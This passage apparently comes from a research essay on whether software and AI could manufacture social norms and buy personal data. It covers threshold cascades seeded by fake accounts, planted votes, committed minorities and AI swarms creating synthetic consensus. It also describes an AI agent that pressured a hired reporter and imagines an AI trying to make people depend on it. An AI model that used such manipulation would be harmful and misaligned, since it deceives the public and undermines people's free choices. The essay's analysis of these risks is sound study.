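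Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would still want a particular feature if they could decide in advance. This question matters to lawsuits over addictive design, because a feature can increase use simply by being enjoyable. For streaks, the answer could depend on the user. The longer a streak has lasted, the more a user loses by missing a day, which helps if she wants to practise Spanish every day. If she has lost interest in Spanish and opens the app only to protect a 200-day streak, she might be glad to have the counter removed. The models of posting above do not include this growing loss, because they treat the reward for each post separately.

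### Bonuses that direct work

Employers have long used pay to direct people, but software can adjust it for each worker and each hour. Ride-hailing companies, for example, offer drivers bonuses for completing a set number of trips within a few days. Suppose a driver earns $10 a trip, and the app offers her another $60 if she completes 40 trips by Sunday night. If she has completed 35 by Sunday afternoon, the last five will bring in $110, or $22 each. A driver who has completed only 15 by then has no realistic chance of the bonus, so the bonus gives him no reason to keep driving.

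The bonus therefore has most influence on drivers who are just short of the target. A company that knew how many trips each driver usually completes in a week could put every driver in that position. It could set a target of 40 for someone who normally completes 36 trips and 55 for someone who normally completes 50. It would then rarely pay bonuses for trips that drivers would have made anyway.

The question about choosing in advance applies here too. A driver who needs money for rent may welcome the bonus, while one who had promised to be home by six may wish the app had not offered it. Drivers are also less free than social media users to ignore a reward, because they depend on the income.

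### AI agents that pay people

In February 2026, RentAHuman opened as an online marketplace where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could hire people. Agents can search profiles and message workers, or advertise a task with a budget. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, the site claimed more than 500,000 registered users from over a hundred countries, and both people and agents posted tasks.

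The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried the site in its first month and earned nothing in two days. No agent contacted him at first, even though he asked for only $5 an hour, so he began applying for tasks, which all turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

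An investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit* reportedly found more than 400,000 duplicate profiles and no completed bookings in data from February. These figures come second-hand from a blog post by the software company Artificial Studio, *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), so they are weaker evidence than the reporter's own experience.

The most careful count is in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026). Searches of RentAHuman and a smaller rival on 31 May found 779 listings that advertised a task. Only 72 had a label identifying the employer as an agent or bot, and these appeared under 20 names. The labels came from users or the platforms, so they do not prove that an AI chose the task. Three-quarters of the 72 listings required some action in the physical world, compared with 45% of those with a human label.

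More than half of the 779 listings had already been cancelled, and the data do not show whether anyone did the work or got paid. Rival sites were nearly empty. RentAHuman's own publicity, on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes live uses such as collecting data for robotics companies and running an AI-managed laundromat. Independent evidence shows offers of work, some apparently from agents, but not a working labour market run by AI.

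Even so, hiring could get particular tasks done more reliably than mass persuasion, because willing people come forward and the employer pays only those who do the work. If an AI needed a photograph of a building, one willing person nearby would be enough, and that person would not have to know what the picture was for.

Paying people works best for tasks that almost anyone can do. Hiring the one official whose signature a plan required would be much harder, and she might report the offer. Paying whole populations would also be expensive, since even $20 each for a million people comes to $20 million. Likes avoid that cost, but in the experiments above they changed behaviour far less than money did.

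## Can software manufacture a social norm?

Paying a million people costs a lot, but an established social norm needs no payments because people enforce it on one another. To create one, software would have to change what people believe others do and expect. Experiments show that seeing other people's choices usually has a small effect on behaviour. A false impression of popularity often fades, but it can last when people benefit from matching one another or rarely see the alternative.

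### How a cascade starts

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before she will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

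If one person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join a lone rioter, so the riot would end there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably report a violent mob in one square and a single troublemaker in the other.

If the crowd is online, software can restore the cascade by adding just one fake account that appears to be taking part. The table shows how this works in the second crowd, whose thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 99.

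| Step | Participants visible, including the fake | Who joins | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The person with threshold 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Both people with threshold 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | The people with thresholds 3 and 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | The people with thresholds 5 and 6 | 7 |

This continues until all 100 have joined. The software could delete the fake account after the second step, because by then three real people are taking part, which is enough to bring in the person with threshold 3. Hiding people is just as easy, and if software concealed the first rioter in the original crowd, nobody else would join. Whoever controls what people see of one another can therefore sometimes change what a group does without changing anyone's preferences.

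In general, let $F(x)$ be the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and let $r_t$ be the share taking part at time $t$. Then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and the process stops when it reaches a share for which $F(r) = r$. Granovetter applied this to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is just below 12.2, about six people riot. If it is just above 12.2, nearly everyone does. A survey of the crowd's average willingness to riot could not distinguish the two cases.

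This sensitivity also makes it hard to know in advance where a fake participant would work. Granovetter considers a city in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% would have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. All 100 people would riot in only about 3% of crowds. Most crowds have several gaps in their thresholds, and one fake participant may extend a cascade only to the next gap. Software could find suitable groups by estimating people's thresholds from their past behaviour, or by adding fake participants to thousands of groups and concentrating on those where it worked.

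### What the model leaves out

The simplest version of the model assumes that everyone sees everyone else and weights them equally. Granovetter also considers a man who will riot once half the crowd does, and who counts each friend twice. If 48 of 100 people are rioting, he would stay out if he counted everyone equally. But if he has 20 friends there and 15 of them are rioting, the crowd looks to him like 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins.

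Friendship often prevented large cascades in Granovetter's simulations. The original crowd would all have rioted as strangers, but with friendships added, the most common result under most settings was a single rioter. In the crowd with the gap, the number rarely went above five to ten. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. A person who joins on a whim may fill a gap that would otherwise have stopped the cascade, which would make a planted participant less decisive.

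The model also takes people's thresholds as given and, in its simplest form, has no way for people to drop out. More importantly, a cascade of behaviour is a norm, on Bicchieri's definition, only if people also believe that others expect them to conform. Millions of people can watch the same video without any of them feeling that they ought to. Showing people how many others have done something gives them only a belief about what others do, and most of the experiments below manipulated that belief.

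### Friends' faces and planted votes

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a message about voting. It included a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had pressed it, and the faces of up to six of the user's friends who had said they had voted. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared these users with about 611,000 who saw the message without the faces and about 613,000 who saw no message.

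The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The same message without the faces had an estimated effect of 0.00 points. Both versions gave the total number of Facebook users who had reported voting, so seeing a few friends who had voted evidently influenced people more than knowing that many strangers had.

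The message also influenced people through their friends. A user's probability of voting rose by about 0.22 percentage points for each close friend who received it, while more distant friends had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. Together, these votes equaled about 0.14% of the voting-age population.

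Seeing faces affected what people told their friends more than it affected whether they voted. The share who pressed "I Voted" was 20.0% among people who saw faces and 18.0% among those who saw the plain message, a difference about five times the effect on actual turnout. Some of the extra clicks probably came from people who would have voted anyway but not mentioned it. Counting such declarations could easily overstate how much an app has changed behaviour.

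Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017, *Social influence and political mobilization*). Turnout was 0.17 percentage points higher among people assigned to receive the messages, but that difference could have been due to chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). Together, the two experiments are reasonable evidence of a small effect.

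Neither experiment created a norm, because many Americans already believed that people ought to vote. Facebook reminded them of that norm and showed them friends who had voted. But a company could show such a message selectively without saying anything false. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, so a platform that showed friends' faces only to one candidate's supporters might decide an equally close election.

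In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) describe a five-month experiment with 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly altered the comments' initial ratings by planting false votes. A single planted upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment. If 5 in 100 readers would otherwise have upvoted it, between 6 and 7 would do so after the planted vote. By the end, comments that started with a planted upvote had ratings about 25% higher on average.

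A planted downvote attracted more downvotes, but other readers upvoted the comment to correct what they saw as an unfair rating, and the two reactions cancelled out. MIT News reports that planted upvotes produced herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, information technology or general news. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, suggested that the difference between upvotes and downvotes might reflect a general friendliness on that site.

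The fake vote could raise ratings by changing people's minds or by attracting more generous voters. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor says the researchers found little evidence that it had attracted different kinds of voters. Within groups of similar users, the proportion of upvotes changed, so opinion change was at least part of the explanation. However, people risk nothing by rating a stranger's comment, and they may resist more when they have something to lose.

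### Does false popularity last?

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited 14,341 people to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. They wanted to see whether the same songs would succeed in every world.

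Popular songs were more dominant in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the hits differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger when the researchers also listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the popularity rankings by giving the most popular song the download count of the least popular one, and so on through the list. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best song largely recovered. In the second half of the experiment, it had slightly more downloads than the worst song in one world (75 to 74) and many more in another (99 to 58), although it had started again from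 the bottom of the list.

Those later counts come from a reanalysis in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), where van de Rijt argues that false popularity usually corrects itself. Suppose only 15% of people would choose option A over option B on their own, but a false count shows that 95% have chosen A. If people give equal weight to their own tastes and the crowd's, 55% of them will choose A, which is still a majority but far smaller than the one they saw. Once these choices have pulled the displayed figure down to 75%, only 45% of the next people will choose A, and its lead will keep shrinking. A false lead can last only if people choose A at least as often as the count shows others have.

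Van de Rijt tested this with 5,068 people recruited online. They made seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two film stars running for president. False counts initially gave about 93% of the choices to the option that people liked less when choosing independently. The first 100 people picked that option about half the time, compared with 31% to 41% of the time among people who saw no counts. But the other option eventually won a majority in all seven cases.

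In another version of the experiment, van de Rijt also showed each new participant only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the software automatically recorded it as the participant's choice. Under this restriction, the false leader kept its majority in two of the seven cases. This is partly a product of the design, since many participants never got to choose the alternative. But a ranked feed also limits what people see, so its owner may need to hide alternatives more than to forge popularity figures.

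Hiding dissent would also be important. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched another after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated that answer 37% of the time, even though the right one was obvious. When one other person gave the right answer, the figure fell to 9%. A manufactured consensus may therefore depend on silencing nearly everyone who disagrees.

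### When people have to match

Van de Rijt notes that false popularity could last longer if people benefited from making the same choice as others or were punished for standing out. Both conditions are common with norms and conventions. For example, a driver who prefers the left side of the road still has good reason to keep right if everyone else does.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied how a small group can overturn such a convention. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired participants at random and asked both to name a face in a photograph. Partners who typed the same name earned money, and those who typed different names lost money. People saw only their own choice and their partner's, but every group soon agreed on a name.

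The researchers then added participants who always used a different name, whatever their partners typed. In the five groups where these committed participants made up less than 25% of the group, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one comparison, a single extra committed participant made the difference between failure and success.

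A minority can win because people judge by their recent experience. Suppose each person remembers her last 12 partners, roughly what Centola and colleagues estimated, and uses whichever name most of them used. If 15% of the group is committed to the new name and everyone else uses the old one, the chance that most of her last 12 partners used the new one is about 0.07%. At 25%, it is about 1.4%, or about twenty times higher. Each convert makes it more likely that others will meet mostly people using the new name. Below the tipping point, converts soon meet enough people using the old name to switch back.

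Centola and colleagues expect the 25% figure to vary, for example with how much past experience people take into account. Their participants had no attachment to a name for a stranger's face, but people may defend a religious or moral norm even when it costs them money. When the researchers modelled a preference for the established convention, a slightly larger minority could still overturn it, but they did not test this on people.

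Making up a quarter of the accounts on Facebook would take a very large number of fake ones, but a small community would need far fewer. In a forum with 300 active members, adding 100 committed fake accounts would make them 25% of the total. Hiring 100 people to post every day would be expensive, but software could run that many accounts cheaply. Centola and colleagues mention research on China's "50 Cent Party", people the government has encouraged to join online discussions anonymously and steer them towards national pride and away from complaints. A platform's owner might not even need fake accounts, because its ranking software could make a real minority of 5% look like 25% by showing their posts more often.

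### Staying because others stay

People can also stay in a practice they dislike even when no one deceives them. Some social media users, for example, stay only because their friends do. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap, and measured it among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). Users wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while others kept their accounts, and $47 to deactivate Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, deactivate TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

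A student may be willing to leave once half her friends have, but stay because each friend is waiting for the others. These results come from students considering a four-week break, so older users or people considering a permanent closure might answer differently.

A platform in this position can keep users without convincing them that it is good for them. It could strengthen the trap by showing them which friends are active but not which have left. A service could help people escape by letting them promise to leave only if enough of their friends did the same. The trap can also spread to other decisions, such as whether to share personal data, if refusing looks suspicious once most people have agreed.

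An AI system whose goal was to make people depend on it could benefit in the same way. If employers, friends and public offices all came to expect people to use an AI assistant, those who disliked it would face growing disadvantages for refusing. Celest-A.I. gains the same advantage in *Friendship Is Optimal*, where each person who leaves makes ordinary life worse for those who remain.

### AI agents in the crowd

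In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery and colleagues (2025) ran a similar naming game with language-model agents instead of people. The agents met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same name. They settled on shared conventions without being told to agree as a group. Groups sometimes favoured particular names even when individual agents had shown no preference, and committed minorities could overturn a convention. So agents that are harmless individually can develop a group bias that tests on single agents would miss. The study does not show that people would adopt the agents' conventions.

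In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested whether people conform to an AI companion. They divided 480 people in Japan into four groups and had a chatbot encourage them to eat more healthily. In three of the groups, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation as another listener. In two of these, Yuu began as a sceptic and was persuaded in the third of five exchanges. In the other group, Yuu remained unconvinced. Participants knew that Yuu was a "dialogue agent".

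When Yuu accepted the advice, participants' own reported acceptance rose sharply, but the differences between the groups' final attitudes were less impressive. People who chatted with Yuu beforehand and then saw it agree moved 0.63 points more on a five-point scale than those whose Yuu stayed unconvinced. They moved only about 0.27 points more than people with no companion, which was not a statistically significant difference. People who saw Yuu agree without having chatted first did no better than people with no companion.

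The unconvinced Yuu had a clearer effect, reducing the change by 0.36 points compared with having no companion. Sasaki and Inaba's evidence that an AI sceptic can weaken persuasion is therefore stronger than their evidence that an AI convert can strengthen it. This fits Asch's finding about a single dissenter, but not the result from the news site, where readers corrected planted downvotes. Getting to know the companion also seems to matter. Among participants who saw Yuu agree, those who had chatted with it first moved 0.43 points more than those who had not. The experiment measured stated intentions at the end of a short conversation, not whether participants later ate differently.

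*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article by Schroeder and colleagues that *Science* published in January 2026, warns of large groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities, remember past conversations and coordinate with one another. These accounts could join a community, learn its habits and make it seem that many independent people agree, which the article calls synthetic consensus.

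Each part of the process is plausible, since language models can write convincing posts, groups of agents can coordinate, and people respond to what others appear to think. But the experiments on human behaviour tested these influences separately, mostly over short periods and on low-stakes choices. A swarm would have to combine them for long enough to change what people expect of one another, which the article forecasts but does not test.

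Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) make a broader theoretical argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*. They describe AI agents as a new force that coordinates culture, because the models researchers use to measure a culture also take part in it. If they are right, AI could shift norms as a side effect of ordinary use, without a malicious operator. Those shifts would also be harder to predict, because the models would keep changing the culture they had learned from.

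The audience for a false consensus may include software. People ask AI agents to search the web and summarise what they find, so an operator could try to mislead the agents instead of the people. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested whether agents would wrongly treat a claim as verified more often when several publishers repeated it, all relying on the same source. The agents used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to prepare briefings.

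The agents made this mistake in 78.3% of cases with several publishers and 75.0% with one, a difference too small to support the hypothesis. This is weak reassurance, because the rate with a single publisher was already so high that extra publishers could hardly raise it much. A stronger model might check its sources better, or it might give more weight to apparent agreement.

### Fake accounts with no audience

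A fake account can influence only the people who see it. In 2023 Meta removed more than 7,000 Facebook accounts belonging to Spamouflage, an operation it linked to China, and found little sign that they had attracted real users. In the threshold model, the whole crowd sees each new participant, which makes manufacturing a norm look easier than it is. A new account on a real platform has no friends or followers, and its posts may reach only other fake accounts.

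Better writing alone would not be enough to manufacture a social norm. The Facebook voting experiment suggests that people respond mainly to close friends, whom a stranger's account cannot easily imitate. An AI that controls the ranking of a feed can choose which real friends a person sees, so it is in a much stronger position than an outsider with thousands of fake accounts. An AI companion that people already trust has a similar advantage.

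Participation won through fake accounts may collapse when people discover the deception. Suppose ten people in a group of 100 will join a campaign once they see 20 others taking part, and the rest will never join. Twenty fake accounts would bring in the ten. If the platform then deleted the fakes, each of the ten would see only nine others and drop out. But if all 100 people were willing to join after seeing 20 others, the same fakes would bring in everyone. Each person would then see 99 real participants and stay even after the fakes were deleted.

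That calculation assumes people care only about numbers. Someone who learns that 20 participants were fake may doubt the others too, and leave even though most of them are real. Exposure could also reveal that many people had conformed reluctantly, like the Oregon landlords who wrongly believed that half of their colleagues would refuse unmarried couples. A convention that is useful to everyone may survive exposure, though, because people who already earn money by matching one another's choices have little reason to stop when they learn who started it.

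Exposure also has to reach everyone who relied on the false information, including anyone who saw only a copy of it. Boots tested corrections among AI agents that had reused one another's reports. When the correction did not identify which later reports depended on the false one, 14.4% of the agents' subsequent decisions were still invalid. When the correction identified those reports, the figure fell to 8.1%, and the agents repaired 36 of 63 reports instead of 16.

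## Why do people trade away their data?

People often say they value privacy but give up personal data for very little, which researchers call the privacy paradox. This is partly because they decide in a hurry and with poor information. Once others have shared their data, a person also has less reason to refuse, because refusing protects her less and can make her look suspicious. A small payment can be enough to start this process by persuading some people to share first.

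### Email addresses for pizza

In 2014, the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker studied privacy through a student project that offered undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 each in Bitcoin. They asked students for their friends' email addresses and promised a random group of the students a free pizza in return. Students who expected a pizza were less likely to protect their friends by making up addresses. In the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017), Athey says that people generally seem unwilling to take even very small actions to preserve their privacy.

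Most students gave the addresses away for nothing, so the pizza mattered less than the headlines suggested. Leadem reports in *Entrepreneur* that only 6% of the students who were not offered pizza supplied fake addresses, so the pizza could have changed the answers of at most about six students in a hundred. Email addresses are also not very private among students at the same university, so the result may not apply to medical records or phone calls.

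Students in the experiment also had to choose a digital wallet for their Bitcoin, and some wallets protected their privacy better than others. The order in which the website listed the wallets influenced their choice, even when that choice conflicted with what they had said about privacy. Reassuring but irrelevant information about encryption also made students less likely to avoid surveillance.

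Leadem reports two explanations from Catalini. People may exaggerate how much they care about privacy, or they may care but decide too quickly to think about the consequences. A gift card experiment by Acquisti, John and Loewenstein is evidence that people are not simply indifferent to privacy. Shoppers started with either a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, and could swap one for the other. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. If people had a fixed price for their privacy, the card they started with would not affect their choice.

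A third explanation is resignation. In a 2015 report, Turow, Hennessy and Draper found that 58% of American adults surveyed wanted control over what marketers knew about them but had come to accept that they had little. People who knew more about marketers' methods were more willing to trade data for discounts, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance were the reason. Explaining the risks would not help someone who is resigned, because she already knows them and would instead need an effective way to refuse.

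### When other people's data reveal yours

Resignation can be reasonable, because companies can learn about a person from data about people who resemble her. A data externality is the effect of one person's data on what others can infer about someone else. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses how these externalities affect the price of data.

Suppose a company wants to know the health scores of two sisters, Ana and Ruth, and the sisters' scores have a correlation of 0.8. Ruth would want at least $2.00 to reveal her score completely, and proportionately less to reveal part of it. If Ana sells her own score, the company can use it to predict Ruth's. The prediction removes 0.8² = 0.64 of the company's uncertainty, measured as variance. Ruth now has only the remaining 0.36 to protect, so she would accept

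$$\$2.00 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = \$0.72.$$

She has already lost $1.28 worth of privacy, and nobody asked her or paid her for it.

Ruth's price keeps falling as more people like her agree to share. The table assumes that any two people's scores have a correlation of 0.8.

| Others who have shared | Share of Ruth's score the company can infer | Payment she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $2.00 |
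| 1 | 64% | $0.72 |
| 2 | 71% | $0.58 |
| 5 | 76% | $0.48 |
| 10 | 78% | $0.44 |

The price never falls below $0.40, because part of Ruth's score is unique to her. When she accepts $0.44, she still values complete privacy at $2.00, but she no longer has the option of keeping it. A low price for data is therefore weak evidence that the seller cares little about privacy.

The sale can also leave people worse off overall. Suppose complete knowledge of either sister is worth 50 cents to the company. Ana does not mind exposure at all and sells for 10 cents. The company gains information worth 50 cents about Ana and 32 cents about Ruth, or 82 cents in total, while Ruth loses $1.28. Together, the three are 46 cents worse off, even though Ana and the company both benefit from the sale.

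Acemoglu and colleagues work out the conditions under which closing such a market would make people better off overall. They find that competition between platforms does not correct the low prices and may make matters worse. They propose an intermediary that would process people's data before a platform received them, so that Ana's data would reveal less about Ruth. This would probably make Ana's data less useful too, since much of what the data reveal about Ruth is also true of Ana.

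The model does not measure how much privacy people lose in practice, and it assumes that they know what companies can already infer about them, which few people do. A company that could predict well who resembles whom could start with the people who care least about privacy and reveal most about others, then make lower offers to the rest. A superintelligence might be very good at choosing that order, but the low prices in the model don't depend on anyone planning them.

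### When silence looks bad

Ruth's refusal protects less than it used to, but it does not count against her, as it would in other markets. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality may have to do so, because buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide. The legal scholar Scott Peppet applied this idea, known as unravelling, to personal data in 2011.

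Suppose drivers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can prove her score by installing a tracker in her car. The insurer assigns every silent driver the average score of the silent group. At first nobody has a tracker, so everyone counts as a 50. Drivers with scores above 50 can get a better price by revealing them. Once they do, the remaining silent drivers have scores between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. Now a driver with a score of 40, who had no reason to disclose before, can get a better price by disclosing. The average then falls to 12.5, then 6.25. After five rounds, only about 3% of drivers are still silent.

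These drivers act on price alone. Unlike the rioters in Granovetter's threshold model, they need not care what others think of them or want to join in. A driver with a score of 30 may have valued her privacy all along and still install the tracker, because withholding her data has become too expensive.

Disclosure usually involves some expense or inconvenience, which can stop the process early. If installing a tracker is as unpleasant as losing 10 points, everyone with a score below 20 stays silent. A driver with exactly 20 gains nothing by disclosing, because she would end up with the equivalent of 10, the average score of the silent group. If the burden fell to 2 points, only drivers below 4 would stay silent. Cheap sensors can therefore increase disclosure even if people's views on privacy do not change.

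Unravelling also requires the insurer to be suspicious enough of customers who withhold their data. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin, people who received no information lowered their estimates too little, so senders with bad news could gain by withholding it. An insurer with years of claims data would be harder to fool. A law can stop unravelling by forbidding insurers to use the information. In the United States, health insurers may not base premiums on genetic test results, so a customer with an excellent result cannot use it to get a discount and make insurers suspicious of everyone else.

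An incentive can turn into a norm. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to the few drivers who accept a tracker. Careful drivers take it, the remaining customers are riskier on average, and their premiums rise, so drivers are now penalized for refusing. So far they are only responding to prices. A norm in Bicchieri's sense may follow once trackers are so common that employers and car-hire firms ask drivers without one to explain why.

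### Tokens for iris scans

World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded under the name Worldcoin, has tested payment for personal data on a very large scale. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and software turns the images into a code for checking that nobody registers twice. The person receives a World ID, which she can use to prove online that she is human. In many countries she has also been able to claim the project's cryptocurrency. The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026) reports that Tools for Humanity, the project's main developer, counts more than 18 million verified people.

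In Kenya the tokens were worth about 7,000 shillings, or roughly $50. Makau (2025) reports in *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination* that more than 350,000 people there registered within a week of the launch. The High Court ruled in May 2025 that the scanning was unlawful. The companies had argued that participation was voluntary and informed, and that nobody had exchanged ordinary money for data. The judge said the tokens were a way of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans" into giving up biometric data, and found that their consent was neither free, specific nor informed (Kenya Law, 2025).

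Some of the judge's reasons would have applied even without payment. The project's local agents had installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf, and the companies had explained too little about what would happen to the data. On the payment itself, the judge argued mainly from how people in need might feel. That argument is plausible, but we can't tell from it how many of them would have refused a scan for a smaller sum. The court barred the companies from collecting more scans unless they adequately assessed the risks and stopped using cryptocurrency to obtain consent, and ordered them to erase the data they had. The Kenyan regulator confirmed the erasure in January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *World's iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*.

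Brazil's data protection authority took a narrower approach in January 2025, banning payment for iris scans but not the scans themselves. Tools for Humanity then proposed a way round the ban. People would get nothing for their own scan, but after 24 hours they could invite friends and earn tokens for each one who was scanned. The authority's technical staff thought this removed the direct link between payment and consent. The board disagreed and kept the ban. In the opinion the board adopted, *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, Sabbat (2025) reasoned that the money would still depend entirely on collecting new people's biometric data.

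The authority was concerned that money could become a person's main or only reason for agreeing, especially if she was short of it. Sabbat noted that the company had put many of its scanning sites in outlying areas with many low-income passers-by. He also described the referral scheme as an attempt at normalisation. That description fits, because the scheme would have paid people to bring in their friends, and a request from a friend is harder to ignore than an advertisement. However, the Brazilian decision was precautionary, and the authority had not yet finished its full investigation.

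Regulators elsewhere reached similar conclusions about payment. In October 2025, the Philippine privacy commission ordered the company to stop processing data after finding that payment had invalidated consent and exploited people's poverty (Damazo-Santos, *Philippines orders Tools for Humanity to halt World App operations, data sharing*, 2025). World's local operator said it would seek a reconsideration, and its representative said, "We don't store, sell, or purchase biometric data" (Daily Tribune, *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order*, 2025). In the same month, Colombia ordered World to close its operations there permanently, objecting to financial incentives without informed consent, among other things. The company appealed and lost, and the order became final in June 2026 (Marcasur, *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure*).

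According to the law firm OlarteMoure's summary, *Sanction for collecting biometric data without consent*, the companies also had to delete the biometric data they had collected there.

Spain's objections to the scans do not depend on payment. Its data protection agency, the AEPD, halted them in March 2024. When the company planned to return in February 2026, it told the agency that it would offer benefits such as digital subscriptions instead of tokens, but the agency still issued a warning. According to the AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026), the company had argued that it did not aim to identify anyone and that users controlled their data on their own phones. The agency answered that a code for recognising whether someone has already registered may well be biometric data, and that users could apparently reach their data only through the company's app. It also asked whether a method without biometrics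 would work as well.

PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* points out that the warning was preventive and did not establish that the company had broken the law. HuffPost's *Worldcoin, el proyecto de Sam Altman que pagaba por escanear tu iris* (2026) reports that the company postponed its return anyway. By then the token had fallen from a peak of $11.79 in March 2024 to about 61 cents.

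World still pays people in some places. Blockworks' *Worldchain Token Transparency Filing* (October 2026) says an Orb scan lets people claim tokens repeatedly where claims are available. But the company now hopes to earn money from businesses that want to know whether they are dealing with a human. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that World plans to charge these businesses fees, keep the service free for users and shrink its operations in most countries. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's co-founder expects almost any transaction to require proof of being human.

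If that happened, people would have a reason to register even without tokens. Suppose a website has 80 human users and 20 bots, none of them verified. Each account has a 20% chance of being a bot. If 60 of the humans verify themselves, 20 humans and 20 bots remain, so an unverified account has a 50% chance of being a bot. If 75 verify themselves, the chance rises to 80%. The website then has a good reason to turn away the last five people, even though they have not changed.

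World is far from having this kind of power. It reported nearly 18 million verified people in March 2026 and only slightly more in October. When it announced its product for banks, it did not name a bank that was using it. Websites could also accept other evidence that a user is human. The pressure to have an iris scan would become serious only if many services required World ID and offered no alternative.

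### Selling phone calls

Data externalities matter less for World's iris scans, which reveal little about anyone else, than for recorded conversations. In September 2025, large numbers of Americans began using Neon, an app that paid them to record their phone calls and sold the recordings to AI companies as training data. It offered 30 cents a minute for calls between two of its users and up to $30 a day for calls to other people. Within days it was among the most popular social apps in Apple's store.

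Neon said that it recorded only its user's side of a call unless the other person also had the app. Even one side of a call can reveal that the other person is ill or has lost her job. She receives no payment and may not know about the recording. The higher rate for calls between users also gave people a reason to recruit their friends, much as World's referral scheme would have done in Brazil.

TechCrunch journalists soon found a security flaw that let a user obtain other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts, and Neon's founder took the app offline. The episode shows how hard such offers are to judge in advance. Users could compare $30 with the inconvenience of being recorded, but they couldn't estimate the chance of a leak or what someone might later do with a sample of their voice.

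### Signals from the brain

Consumer headsets and earbuds sold for meditation, sleep and concentration can already record the brain's electrical activity using electroencephalography (EEG). In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), the legal scholar Nita Farahany argues that people may give up this information as readily as they gave up their browsing histories, because each device will offer something useful in return. She proposes a right to "cognitive liberty", which would cover mental privacy, freedom of thought and control over one's own brain.

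Farahany does not want to ban the devices. Her proposed right would also protect people who want to monitor or alter their own brains, for instance to manage epilepsy or migraine. She worries mainly about who else gets access. Some employers already use headbands or caps to detect tiredness in drivers and miners, which could prevent fatal accidents but could also start to unravel privacy at work. If alert drivers volunteered their records to get the best shifts, a driver who refused to wear the cap would seem to be hiding her fatigue.

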